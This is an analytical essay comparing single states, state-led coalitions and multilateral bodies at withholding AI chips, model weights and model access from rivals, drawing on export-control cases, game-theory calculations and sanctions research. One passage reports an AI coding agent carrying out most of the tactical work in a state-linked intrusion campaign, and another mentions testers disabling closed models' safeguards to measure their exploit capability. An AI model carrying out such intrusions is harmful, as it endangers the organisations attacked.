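# Can multilateral bodies withhold advanced technology from rivals as effectively as single states?

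## What it means to withhold a technology, and who does it

Governments have long tried to keep militarily useful technology from rival states. They usually do this through export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge to a foreign recipient. A government can set these controls alone or agree with others on what none of them will sell, as the United States and its allies did during the Cold War through a committee known as CoCom. The choice now matters for artificial intelligence because some proposals would place the most advanced systems in a project run jointly by several governments. Those governments would have to keep the technology from rivals despite differences in their trade, alliances and views of the threat. Could they do it as effectively as a single state?

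A single government can act faster than a group, whose members must first agree. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, an American designer of AI chips, that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export two of its processors to China and Russia, according to the company filing in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic began shutting off two models for every customer within hours of a US directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By contrast, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 42 states that draws up common lists of arms and dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses), can take up to three years to add one item, according to an estimate in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*,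 a study from the Washington research institute CSIS.

The group may cover suppliers outside any one member's borders. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on AI chips. These machines are a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others, and ASML is outside the United States. After the first broad US chip controls of October 2022, one US official conceded that the controls would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined.

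### Goods, secrets and use

In AI, a government can withhold goods, secrets or use of the technology. The goods are advanced chips and the machines that make them. They are bulky enough to count, and they need maintenance, so the supplier keeps some leverage even after a sale. Without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

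Secrets are different because no government can take back a copy once a rival has it. They include research methods and, above all, model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Use means remote access to a model or to computing power in somebody else's data centre. Because the provider keeps the model file and the hardware, it can close the account. Denial of use is therefore the easiest kind of denial to impose or lift, but it works only while the provider knows who its customers are.

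US law can treat these three very differently, and in November 2026 it tightened control over use while dropping a standing control on secrets. Until then, Chinese firms that could not import the best chips could still rent them in data centres abroad, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, then extended the controls to remote access. BIS (2026) described the change as bringing remote computing into line with shipped hardware. Chips now need a licence if they are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later takes on such customers, according to National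 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule removed model weights from the control list. They had been listed since January 2025, but BIS had stopped enforcing the framework around that listing within months.

### Five ways a rival still gets the technology

The simplest way around a control is to buy the technology lawfully elsewhere. Specialists use the term "foreign availability" for a rival's ability to get an equivalent good from a supplier outside the control. Gina Raimondo, US commerce secretary when the chip controls began, said that in setting the rules she had to make sure China could not just buy the same things from Japan, Korea or Europe. A rival can also buy before a ban takes effect. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines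 for three years of expansion, which weakens any later ban on sales.

Diversion means moving a lawfully sold item to a forbidden user, typically through a middleman in a third country. In November 2026 President Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China illegally, the third such order that year, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. The new BIS rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable.

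Secrets are the most vulnerable to theft, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used an AI coding agent against about thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, but the agent did most of the tactical work, so such attempts are beginning to require less human effort.

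Release by a member happens when a government or firm on the controlling side sells, shares or publishes what its partners withhold. This need not break any rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed US licence policy for certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. European lawmakers have since complained that the United States wants to block sales of European machines to China while still allowing some American firms to sell AI chips there. Publication is the most complete form of release, because anyone, including a rival, can download the weights of an open-weight model. American companies such as Meta pioneered the release of such models.

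Finally, a rival can develop the technology itself. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. British and American government institutes tested it on 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, full control over what code the target runs, whereas the most capable closed models did so on about twenty tasks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not see the full gap. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing.

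In practice, a rival may combine these routes, for example by designing its own model and training it on imported chips. The size of a group affects the routes differently. Each new member with a relevant industry removes a place where the rival could buy the technology, but it also adds companies, ports and staff through which the technology can leak, and one more government that may change its mind.

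### Single states, state-led coalitions and multilateral bodies

A single state decides under its own law and enforces the decision through its own officials. It may also claim authority to regulate goods or firms abroad, usually because they use its technology. This is called extraterritorial control, and the main American version is the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Since December 2024, the rule has covered foreign chipmaking machines that contain any US-origin integrated circuit, a definition that CSIS reads as including effectively every chip on earth. Officials within a single state can also disagree. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary in 2026, reportedly opposed the smuggling crackdown that the president ordered.

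In a state-led coalition, one state sets most of the policy and presses the others to follow. The chip controls became a coalition effort of this kind in 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands, after American persuasion, required licences to export chipmaking equipment under their own laws. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in late 2026, would make the pressure explicit by extending US restrictions to allies' equipment if they did not adopt comparable ones within 150 days.

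Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, belongs in the same class. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration pledging to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) provides for working groups and cooperation in enforcing the signatories' "respective policies", but not for a joint vote on exports. On the day of the signing, BIS announced its remote-access rule, which put new licence requirements on chips for two of the new signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and shut chip designers in a third, Israel, out of a favoured category.

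A multilateral body is an organisation or standing arrangement in which several governments share decisions under agreed rules, which vary widely. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes the accusation that Russia has used this power to stop updates to its control lists. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has a board of 35 states, with 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and appointing its director general requires a two-thirds majority of that board. The agency can only report a violation, while the UN Security Council decides on sanctions and each state carries them out at home.

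Shared decisions thus still depend on national laws, which differ, so an ally may agree with a policy but lack the legal power to copy it. The European Union cannot oblige its members to control semiconductor technology. The Netherlands imposed controls in 2023 under a clause that lets each member state do so for reasons of public security. CSIS found that most American allies have no counterpart to the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and that their powers to block named foreign companies are weaker than Washington's or absent.

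Whether an arrangement is multilateral depends more on who makes its decisions than on what it is called. By that test, much of the available evidence concerns coalitions with a dominant member. Treating their record as evidence about multilateral bodies would credit shared decision-making with results that may have come from one state's pressure.

### Why members want different things

The Dutch dispute with Washington over the MATCH Act shows most of the ways allies' interests differ, the clearest being export revenue. ASML earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue in China, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that a full ban on servicing machines there could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. The United States would bear none of that loss directly. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must therefore acknowledge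 and offset the uneven costs if it wants allied controls to last.

A government's distance from the threat also affects its willingness to withhold technology. In a passage in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), the Center for European Policy Analysis points out that Europe's main security problem is Russia. A government that ranks China second will accept less commercial loss to slow its progress. Exposure to retaliation also makes governments more reluctant. China's ambassador in The Hague warned that Dutch alignment with the American controls would "not be without consequences", and some Japanese policymakers and industry leaders feared that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt firms with many Chinese customers.

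Governments also have ambitions for their own industries. Dutch lawmakers object that the bill would undermine Europe's strategic autonomy, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in the dispute, but the trade minister's position that the Netherlands will not let others dictate its policies is on the parliamentary record. States without strong AI firms may see less reason to choose a side. Mint's *U.S. Asks Countries To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, drawing on Reuters, reports that Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and China's rival initiative, and that the State Department responded by drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both.

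### Four measures of effectiveness

A control can do well on one count and badly on another, so it helps to keep four apart.

- Delay is how much later the rival reaches a given capability than it otherwise would have.
- Quantity obtained is how much of the technology the rival gets in spite of the control. A handful of chips is enough to study the design, while training a large model takes thousands. The January 2026 policy sets a quantity openly: shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, under the text in the Federal Register.
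- Duration is how long the policy lasts. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, would need a licence indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nine months later came the looser review policy for certain chips. A single state can reverse itself as quickly as it acts.
- Substitution is whether denial spurs the rival to build its own version. Dassen has warned that cutting off sales would push Chinese firms to develop machines faster. He has revenue to protect, but the mechanism is plausible, since a ban hands domestic producers a market without foreign competition.

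A ban may delay a rival by two years at first but also lead it to develop substitutes, so that ten years later it has an industry that foreign suppliers can't disrupt.

Duration is on the public record, and trade data give some idea of quantity. Delay and substitution are harder to measure because both require a comparison with the progress the rival would have made without the control, which nobody can observe. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a model released in May 2024 on Nvidia chips that it had stockpiled before October 2022, and it trained its better-known R1 on a type of chip that the United States did not restrict until October 2023. One can conclude that the controls failed, since strong models appeared anyway, or that these models are weak evidence about the controls, since the chips predate them, and that DeepSeek would have done better still with free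 access. Researchers can look at earlier trends or at similar technologies that nobody controlled, but each method depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the control.

Groups and single states are also hard to compare because no one knows how a single state would have fared with a technology that a group controlled, or the reverse. Governments tend to seek partners when they lack the means to act alone, so a group's poor record may partly reflect harder cases.

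### Who holds what in 2026

Control over AI is concentrated, but in different places for different parts of the technology. A few firms in the United States and China make the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the two countries together also hold roughly nine-tenths of the computing capacity behind such models. The cost of staying at the leading edge grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year, which keeps most other states out.

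Chips have a longer supply chain. American companies lead in design, Taiwan fabricates most of the advanced processors, and South Korea is a major supplier of the memory used with them. The Netherlands and Japan make much of the essential production machinery, and Germany controls other chokepoints. The consulting firm Accenture has estimated that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer.

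The US government can cut off access to American models without asking anyone, although China has its own models and Chinese firms publish many of them. But it cannot stop the sale of chipmaking machines just by giving orders to American firms. It also needs the consent of the Dutch and Japanese governments, or the means to override them.

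## What theory predicts: suppliers, secrets and voting rules

The strongest theoretical argument for acting as a group is that withholding a technology requires every capable supplier to take part, and one government rarely has authority over all of them. A group can also protect its smaller members from retaliation. Mertens (2022), in *The Determinants of Retaliation in International Economic Conflict*, argues that rich states can deter countermeasures with their economic weight, while weaker ones use the support of international organisations to avoid them.

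The strongest case for a single state acting alone is that each additional government adds more ways for the effort to fail. If one state already controls something the rival cannot get elsewhere, bringing in partners adds these risks without closing any gap in supply.

Which argument is stronger depends on what the governments are withholding. The calculations below show why. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real governments. Unless the text says otherwise, the calculations assume independence, meaning that one member's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails.

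### Goods: one willing seller is enough

Suppose three states make equivalent chipmaking machines, and each could meet the rival's whole demand. If one state bans exports while the other two keep selling, the rival still gets its machines, and the first state loses sales for no benefit.

A ban agreed by three suppliers holds only if all of them comply. If each complies with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that the ban holds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With five suppliers it falls to 0.59, and with ten to 0.35.

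Now suppose that one state makes the only such machine and complies with a probability of 0.95. Its probability of success is also 0.95, which is better than either result above. Three equal suppliers could match it only if each complied with a probability of more than 0.98. But the state has this advantage because it is the only supplier, so one of three competing suppliers would not have the same success by acting alone.

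Economists describe this situation as a weakest-link public good. A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not help to provide it. In this case the benefit is the security that comes from the rival's lacking the machine. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each member contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also be the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). A sea wall is a weakest-link good because the town floods at the lowest stretch, however high the rest may be. If x₁ to xₙ are the members' contributions, the amount available to all of them is

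X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

This formula is less discouraging for groups than it looks, because when the smallest contribution decides the result, a member that does little destroys its own benefit too. If contributions added up instead, it could still enjoy what the others provide. Theory therefore predicts the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, and the experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this. With export bans, however, governments are most tempted to cheat when all the others comply, because the cheater gains a customer whom all its competitors have turned away.

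Few real goods are perfectly interchangeable, and few suppliers can increase output immediately. If each of the three states could meet only a third of the rival's demand, a ban by one would cut deliveries by a third until the others built more capacity. Partial bans can also raise prices. Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) uses trade theory to argue that, for easily replaced goods, raising prices requires control of more than half of productive capacity. Few countries have that much, and none keeps it for long. A single supplier cannot deny a rival coal, for example. In Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell says that if Australia refused to sell coal to China, Chinese buyers would pay more elsewhere and adapt. A single provider likewise cannot deny a rival remote use of an AI model if another provider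 offers an equivalent one.

The calculation above assumes that members act independently, but one member's sale can prompt another's. During the Cold War, the Japanese firm Toshiba refused Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of Cold War and current export controls. The calculation counts the first French sale as complete failure, so it leaves out any further harm from Toshiba's later sale, even though a second seller can increase the quantity and quality of what the rival obtains. A shared sense of danger can instead keep members compliant. If the three members always complied or failed together, their joint probability of success would be 0.9 instead of 0.73.

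### How governments persuade one another to comply

How likely a government is to comply depends on what it could earn by selling and what it expects its partners to do. *Instrumental or Symbolic?* (Walentek, 2019) follows earlier work by Lisa Martin in treating cooperation on sanctions as a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, even though both would be better off if both cooperated.

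Let b be the benefit a state gets from its partner's sanctions and c the cost of imposing its own. If both states impose sanctions, each gets b − c. If only one does, it loses c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get zero. With b = 10 and c = 4, each state gets 6 if both impose sanctions. A state that defects by not imposing them gets 10 instead of 6 if its partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −4 if its partner does not. Both states therefore defect in a single round.

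Repetition can change this, because a state that cheats today may lose its partner's cooperation tomorrow. In Walentek's model, cooperation can last if w, the probability that the two states will meet again, satisfies

w ≥ c/b.

In the example, w must be at least 0.4. If lost sales raise the cost from 4 to 8, w must be at least 0.8. The same formula applies to reputation, with w replaced by the probability that a state knows how its partner behaved in the past. A standing organisation can raise both values, since its members meet regularly and can see what the others have done. It has to raise them further when the goods are lucrative.

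For a fully interchangeable good the game is different, because one state's ban alone makes neither state safer. The state that keeps selling gains only its partner's former customers, whose value we can call s. If its partner keeps the ban, each state prefers to keep it too when b − c is greater than s. With the first set of numbers above, both would keep it if the customers were worth 3, and either would break it if they were worth 7. At 3, the main obstacle is each state's doubt that the other will keep the ban, which inspections and shared licensing data can reduce. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) similarly finds that self-enforcing institutions can leave members better off than if each acted separately when the good is "weaker-link", a milder form in which the smallest contribution counts most but the others count too.

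In *Coercive Cooperation*, Martin (1992) models three ways that countries come to impose sanctions together. In the first, coincidence, their interests already overlap. In the second, coadjustment, they face a prisoners' dilemma, and institutions can help them cooperate. In the third, coercion, a powerful state makes its partners join. Coadjustment is closest to a multilateral body and coercion to a state-led coalition, although a real arrangement may combine them.

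Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, adds that one state usually takes the lead while others are tempted to leave the work to it. The leader can seek their cooperation through threats or promises on other issues, but this works only if they believe it will follow through. The leader is more credible if it accepts heavy costs itself or makes its commitment through an international institution, because backing down would then do more damage to its reputation at home and abroad. Across 99 sanctions cases after 1945, costly measures coincided with high levels of cooperation. Martin notes that such data may miss cases where no state took the lead, because there may have been no sanctions to record.

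A 1982 dispute shows how a threat can lack credibility. The Reagan administration threatened its NATO allies with a trade war to make them sanction the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland. Meanwhile, American firms lobbied Congress for weaker sanctions, and some legislators proposed ending the unilateral American measures. Martin infers that Congress would not have supported a trade war, so the allies had reason to doubt the threat.

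A credible leader can improve the result in the three-supplier example. If the leader complies with a probability of 0.95 and its pressure raises each partner's probability of complying from 0.9 to 0.97, the ban holds with a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.73. But if the leader starts selling to the rival, as European lawmakers complain the United States has done with AI chips, its partners have less reason to comply.

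Drezner is more sceptical of groups. He argues that coalitions without an international organisation tend to weaken after the initial agreement, as governments backslide and firms evade the rules, which gives the target reason to wait. An organisation can counter this by reassuring members about one another, helping governments resist domestic lobbies and compensating those who lose most. Without one, in his words, "a small and sturdy stick is better than a large and brittle one", a judgement based partly on statistical tests of past sanctions. Much of this theory concerns sanctions meant to change a rival's policy. Withholding technology can succeed without any concession from the rival, but it depends just as much on enforcement.

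### When one state controls the chokepoint

The best-known theory of how a state can come to hold such a position is weaponised interdependence. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. Companies join the hub that others already use, which makes it more useful and harder to replace. A state with authority over the hub can then shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

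A state needs both authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority, meaning laws, regulators and the power to give orders to companies. If several states have hubs, they may have to coordinate.

In two of their cases, a government met the first condition but fell short on the second. SWIFT, a banking cooperative near Brussels, carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions. The European Union had authority over SWIFT but lacked a strong common regulator, and could control it only when member states agreed unanimously on formal sanctions, which they did under American prodding. The United States had a similar problem with the internet. Many of the main companies and connections were American, so its agencies could collect large amounts of information. But it had no institutions that could make those companies cut other countries off.

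Farrell and Newman also describe limits to their theory. Oil has too many suppliers to offer a single point of control. States that feel threatened may leave a network or build their own, and China seems to have reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips after the United States decided to exclude the telecoms company ZTE from global supply chains. Losing its European allies would hurt Washington most, because they control some of the hubs or could build credible alternatives.

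Other scholars doubt that a theory drawn from banking and the internet fits machines and chips. For physical goods, *Technology and Economic Statecraft* instead defines a chokepoint as a place where a state has leverage over an input that a task cannot continue without. A bank has to use the same messaging system as other banks, but a chip factory can change suppliers if another machine does the job. *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains* (2022) applies a similar criticism to American controls on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, using chip-design software and chipmaking equipment as its cases. It concludes that how long a chokepoint lasts depends on how firms in the supply chain are linked, which of them dominate it, and how the controls change their commercial interests.

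The main weakness of single-state control is that it can erode over time. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, expects technologies that require massive fixed investment to be harder to displace, which would favour the makers of advanced chip machinery. But using a chokepoint can weaken it. When China withheld rare-earth minerals from Japan in 2010, it appeared to gain leverage at first, but the move weakened its ability to apply such pressure in the long term. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes a political version of the problem, in which the dominant state extends its controls beyond the original chokepoint, allies become reluctant to enforce them, and the target adapts.

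A sole supplier's compliance cannot stop a rival from finding a substitute. If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of doing so each year, the chokepoint has only a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years.

### Secrets: every copy adds a risk

A rival needs only one copy of a secret, so each custodian, meaning an organisation that holds a complete copy, is another place to obtain it. If a custodian has a 0.95 probability of keeping a secret for a year, its probability of keeping it for three years is 0.95³, or 0.86. If nine custodians hold copies, all nine must keep the secret in each of the three years, and the probability of that is 0.95²⁷, or 0.25. To match a single custodian, each of the nine would have to reduce its annual risk of loss from 5 per cent to less than 0.6 per cent.

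In theory, groups have more trouble guarding secrets than withholding goods. Adding a member that makes chipmaking machines removes a possible supplier, which can justify the added risk that the member will break the ban. Sharing a secret with another member usually adds the risk of a leak without removing a supplier.

The exception is a state that would otherwise develop the technology itself. If nine states would each build their own version, a joint project that replaced all nine with one well-guarded site would leave one place to steal it from instead of nine. A single state that lets nine companies hold the same secret also creates nine places to steal it from. The number of governments therefore matters less than the number of usable copies. Some proposals would reduce that number by splitting a model's weights among members.

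The comparison also depends on whether members are equally secure. Nine excellent custodians, each with a 0.99 probability of keeping a secret for a year, together have a 0.76 probability of keeping it for three years. One careless custodian with an annual probability of 0.8 has a three-year probability of 0.51. If one of the nine is that careless, the group's probability falls to 0.40. Excluding that member would raise it to 0.79, so a body may gain more from being able to refuse copies to a careless member than from raising the average standard of security.

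Correlated risks reduce the group's disadvantage, as long as each custodian's own risk stays the same. If nine custodians all rely on the same software, one flaw may expose them together, and several leaks of the same secret do little more harm than one. If all nine always fail together, the probability of keeping the secret for three years is again 0.86. If 3 percentage points of each custodian's 5 per cent annual risk come from a common cause and the rest from separate ones, the probability is about 0.52. But a shared system could also make each custodian less safe, because attackers would gain more by breaking into it.

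How long the secret must last also matters. If a rival will discover a method on its own within a year, the nine equal custodians have a 0.63 probability of protecting it until then, compared with 0.95 for a single custodian. That gap is about half as wide as the gap over three years.

### Voting rules: what happens without agreement

Members must adopt a restriction before they can comply with it. Suppose a body has five members, each independently 80 per cent likely to favour restricting a new technology. If adoption requires consensus, all five must favour the restriction, and the probability of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

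The default, meaning the outcome when members cannot agree, can also be reversed, so that the technology starts out restricted and releasing it requires consensus. The members, their views and their power to block a decision stay the same. Each member favours release with a probability of 20 per cent, so all five do so with a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent. The technology therefore stays restricted more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

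| Decision rule | Each member 80% likely to favour restriction | Each member 40% likely to favour restriction |
|---|---:|---:|
| One state decides alone | 80% | 40% |
| Majority of five | 94% | 32% |
| All five must agree to restrict | 33% | 1% |
| All five must agree to release | Over 99.9% | 92% |

*Illustrative probabilities that the technology is restricted, assuming independent votes.*

Majority voting strengthens whichever view is more common. It makes five security-minded governments stricter than one of them would be alone, and five governments reluctant to restrict more permissive. Doubling the membership to ten would lower the chance of a consensus to restrict from 33 to 11 per cent, but it would also make a consensus to release, already unlikely, even less likely. The default therefore matters at least as much as the number of members.

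In his work on public goods, Hirshleifer notes that weakest-link situations tend to arise where each individual has a veto over the total provided. A member of a multilateral body can have such a veto because the rules let it block a restriction, or because it has a factory that can make and sell what the others withhold.

Some technologies are easier to restrict by default than others. Companies usually develop and sell a product before governments put it on a control list, so a group that controls private exports often has to agree before it can restrict the product. Delay then favours the exporter, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where adding an item can take years. A body that holds the technology could require a vote before anyone receives a copy. That would also make it harder to share the technology for legitimate purposes, and a frustrated member might leave or build its own version.

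The voting rule matters less when governments influence one another's votes. If the five governments always voted alike, every rule in the first column would produce restriction 80 per cent of the time. A vote to restrict also does not guarantee compliance, because an outvoted member that makes the technology may enforce the decision half-heartedly. If four willing suppliers each comply with a probability of 0.9 and an outvoted fifth with a probability of 0.6, the ban holds only 39 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent if all five are willing. Consensus is harder to reach, but it can leave fewer members with a grievance against the decision.

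### Vetoes inside a single state

Defenders of multilateral bodies can reply that a single state is also a group. Its policy may need the support of a president, a legislature, a licensing agency, the courts and the main exporting firms. Political scientists call actors whose agreement a policy requires "veto players". If five domestic veto players each support a control with a probability of 0.99, the state's overall probability is 0.95, the figure used above for the sole supplier. If each does so with a probability of only 0.9, the overall probability falls to 0.59, below the 0.73 for three disciplined members.

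Recent American policy gives some support to this reply. By August 2025 the Trump administration had reversed its April restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip and on chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. No foreign partner had to approve either decision. Domestic actors can also push for stricter controls. In the same study, a former Biden administration official describes a daily fight against the Defense Department and other agencies that wanted to add to the list of restricted technologies. With a longer list, officials must decide more licence applications and allies must accept more lost sales.

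Joining an international body can help a state stick to its own policy. Drezner argues that international organisations help governments resist domestic pressure to abandon sanctions, and in Martin's account an institution makes backing down more damaging. A government that might otherwise give in to an exporting firm can point to its international commitments.

Each state that joins a group brings its own domestic disagreements. If three suppliers each have five domestic veto players, and each player has a 0.99 probability of upholding the ban, the ban holds with a probability of 0.86, compared with 0.95 if one such state controls the whole supply. A state can also overrule an agency or prosecute a firm that breaks the law, but, as Walentek notes, no comparable authority can enforce an agreement between governments.

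## What statistics on economic sanctions show

Governments have imposed economic sanctions often enough, both alone and together, for researchers to compare the results statistically. Sanctions restrict trade, finance or aid to put pressure on another government, and some of them are export bans. Researchers call the government that imposes sanctions the sender and the government it aims at the target. Most studies count sanctions as a success if the target gives the sender at least part of what it demanded. These statistics are only indirect evidence about technology controls, which can succeed without any concession from the target. They are still relevant because, under either policy, partners may drop out and outsiders may sell to the target.

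### Larger coalitions won fewer concessions

Early statistical studies did not find that sanctions succeed more often when the sender has partners, contrary to a common assumption. Many of them used a dataset that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled from cases between 1914 and 1990. They rated each case by how far the sender achieved the policy outcome it wanted. Hufbauer explained in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, that satisfying an outraged public at home did not count. When Drezner reviewed the research in 2000, he knew of no test in which more cooperation went with significantly more success. He knew of at least four studies in which the successful cases had the least cooperation.

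The partners may have promised to take part and then done little. Drezner checked this possibility by comparing the dataset's four levels of cooperation with trade figures and estimates of the economic harm to the target.

| Cooperation with the main sender | Cases | Share of target's trade with all senders | Cost to target, share of national product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61 | 18% | 1.0% |
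| Minor | 24 | 20% | 1.9% |
| Modest | 15 | 38% | 2.1% |
| Significant | 10 | 56% | 3.6% |

*Averages for 110 sanctions cases, from Drezner's analysis.*

Senders got the highest level of cooperation in only about one case in eleven, but those coalitions did more than three times as much economic damage as single senders. Higher economic costs usually make a target more willing to concede. With costs and several other factors held constant, however, each step up in cooperation was associated with significantly smaller concessions.

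Drezner tested several explanations. One was that coalitions form over the most serious disputes, in which a target would resist anybody. Cooperation should then be more common when the dispute is over territory or the governments involved are already hostile, but he found no significant link with either. Another was that partners unite around a principle, such as respect for borders, and then cannot accept a compromise. Sanctions over violated sovereignty should then last longer than others, but they did not.

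The figures fitted the idea that coalitions fail because members drop out better. In the 24 cases where an international organisation had called for the sanctions or enforced them, the pattern reversed, and more cooperation went with larger concessions. This result was statistically significant when Drezner measured the size of the concession, but narrowly missed significance when he measured how far the target met the sender's demand.

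In Drezner's estimates, support from an organisation made a large difference to a coalition but left it only slightly ahead of a state acting alone. For the size of concessions, a coalition at the highest level of cooperation scored 1.8 points below a single sender on the model's scale if no organisation supported it, and 0.5 points above if one did. On his other measure, the advantage with support was only 0.2 points. These estimates hold costs constant, so they leave out whatever a coalition gains by doing more economic damage.

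The American grain embargo of 1980 shows how members can abandon a coalition. Eight days after President Carter announced it over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their own sales. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent more than the market price, and Argentina withdrew. Australia and then Canada increased their sales, and Soviet grain imports reached a record 31 million tonnes that year. The United States lifted the embargo in 1981. The dataset still rates cooperation in this case as fairly high because it records what governments promised at the start. However, grain has many more sellers than advanced chipmaking machines do.

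Miers and Morgan (2002), in *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success*, offer another explanation using a spatial model, which treats each disputed issue as a dimension and each government's preferred outcome as a point. If all the senders care about the same issue, such as a weapons programme, any move the target makes towards them pleases them all. If some care more about the weapons and others about human rights, the target can offer a deal that satisfies one camp and splits the coalition.

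### Newer data point to institutions rather than numbers

The early result did not recur in a larger dataset, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), which contains 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, including threats that the sender never carried out. In *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, Bapat and Morgan (2009) used TIES to repeat the comparison and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. The success of multilateral sanctions depended on the number of issues at stake and on whether an international institution took part.

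A target that expects to lose may give in to a threat before any sanctions begin. A study of imposed sanctions alone misses these successes and is left with the more stubborn targets. If institutions make threats more convincing, such a study will understate how much institutions contribute.

Sanctions researchers had also reached conflicting results because they used different statistical models. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) therefore ran a regression for every possible combination of 18 factors that earlier work had linked to success, 262,143 in all. They counted a case as a success if the target gave in wholly or partly, or if the two sides negotiated a settlement. Across 842 cases, two factors, severe cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution, were associated with success whatever else the model contained.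 Both results held when they analysed threats and imposed sanctions separately. Having more than one sender made no consistent difference in any of these analyses.

This need not contradict Bapat and Morgan. Multilateral sanctions may succeed more often because institutions tend to be involved in them. If so, the number of senders would explain little once the model includes institutional involvement. But the 2013 tests estimated each factor's effect separately, so they did not cover Drezner's claim that extra partners help more when an institution is involved.

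Drezner identifies a main sender in every case, and in more than half of them it was the United States. His 24 cases with institutional support may therefore include state-led coalitions that an organisation endorsed, rather than ones whose members shared the decisions equally. These cases are better evidence that institutional support helps a leading state than that an institution without a leading state would do as well.

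Export restrictions, the sanctions most like technology controls, were associated with less success in the full set of TIES cases, although the link was statistically significant in only about half of the models. Among sanctions that senders actually imposed, even the direction of the link was unclear.

### Which organisations stop their members from selling

When sanctions cut off trade, other states may replace it, a practice researchers call sanctions-busting. Early's *Busted Sanctions*, a study of more than 60 years of American sanctions, concludes that America's closest allies often did the most to undermine them.

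Early and Spice (2015), in *Economic Sanctions, International Institutions, and Sanctions Busters*, tested whether international organisations can prevent sanctions busting, in which other countries trade extensively with the target. They measured this trade rather than whether the target made concessions, so their results come closer to measuring whether sanctions denied the target goods. Early writes in *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that the test covered 164 cases from 1950 to 2002 and the five organisations that imposed sanctions most actively.

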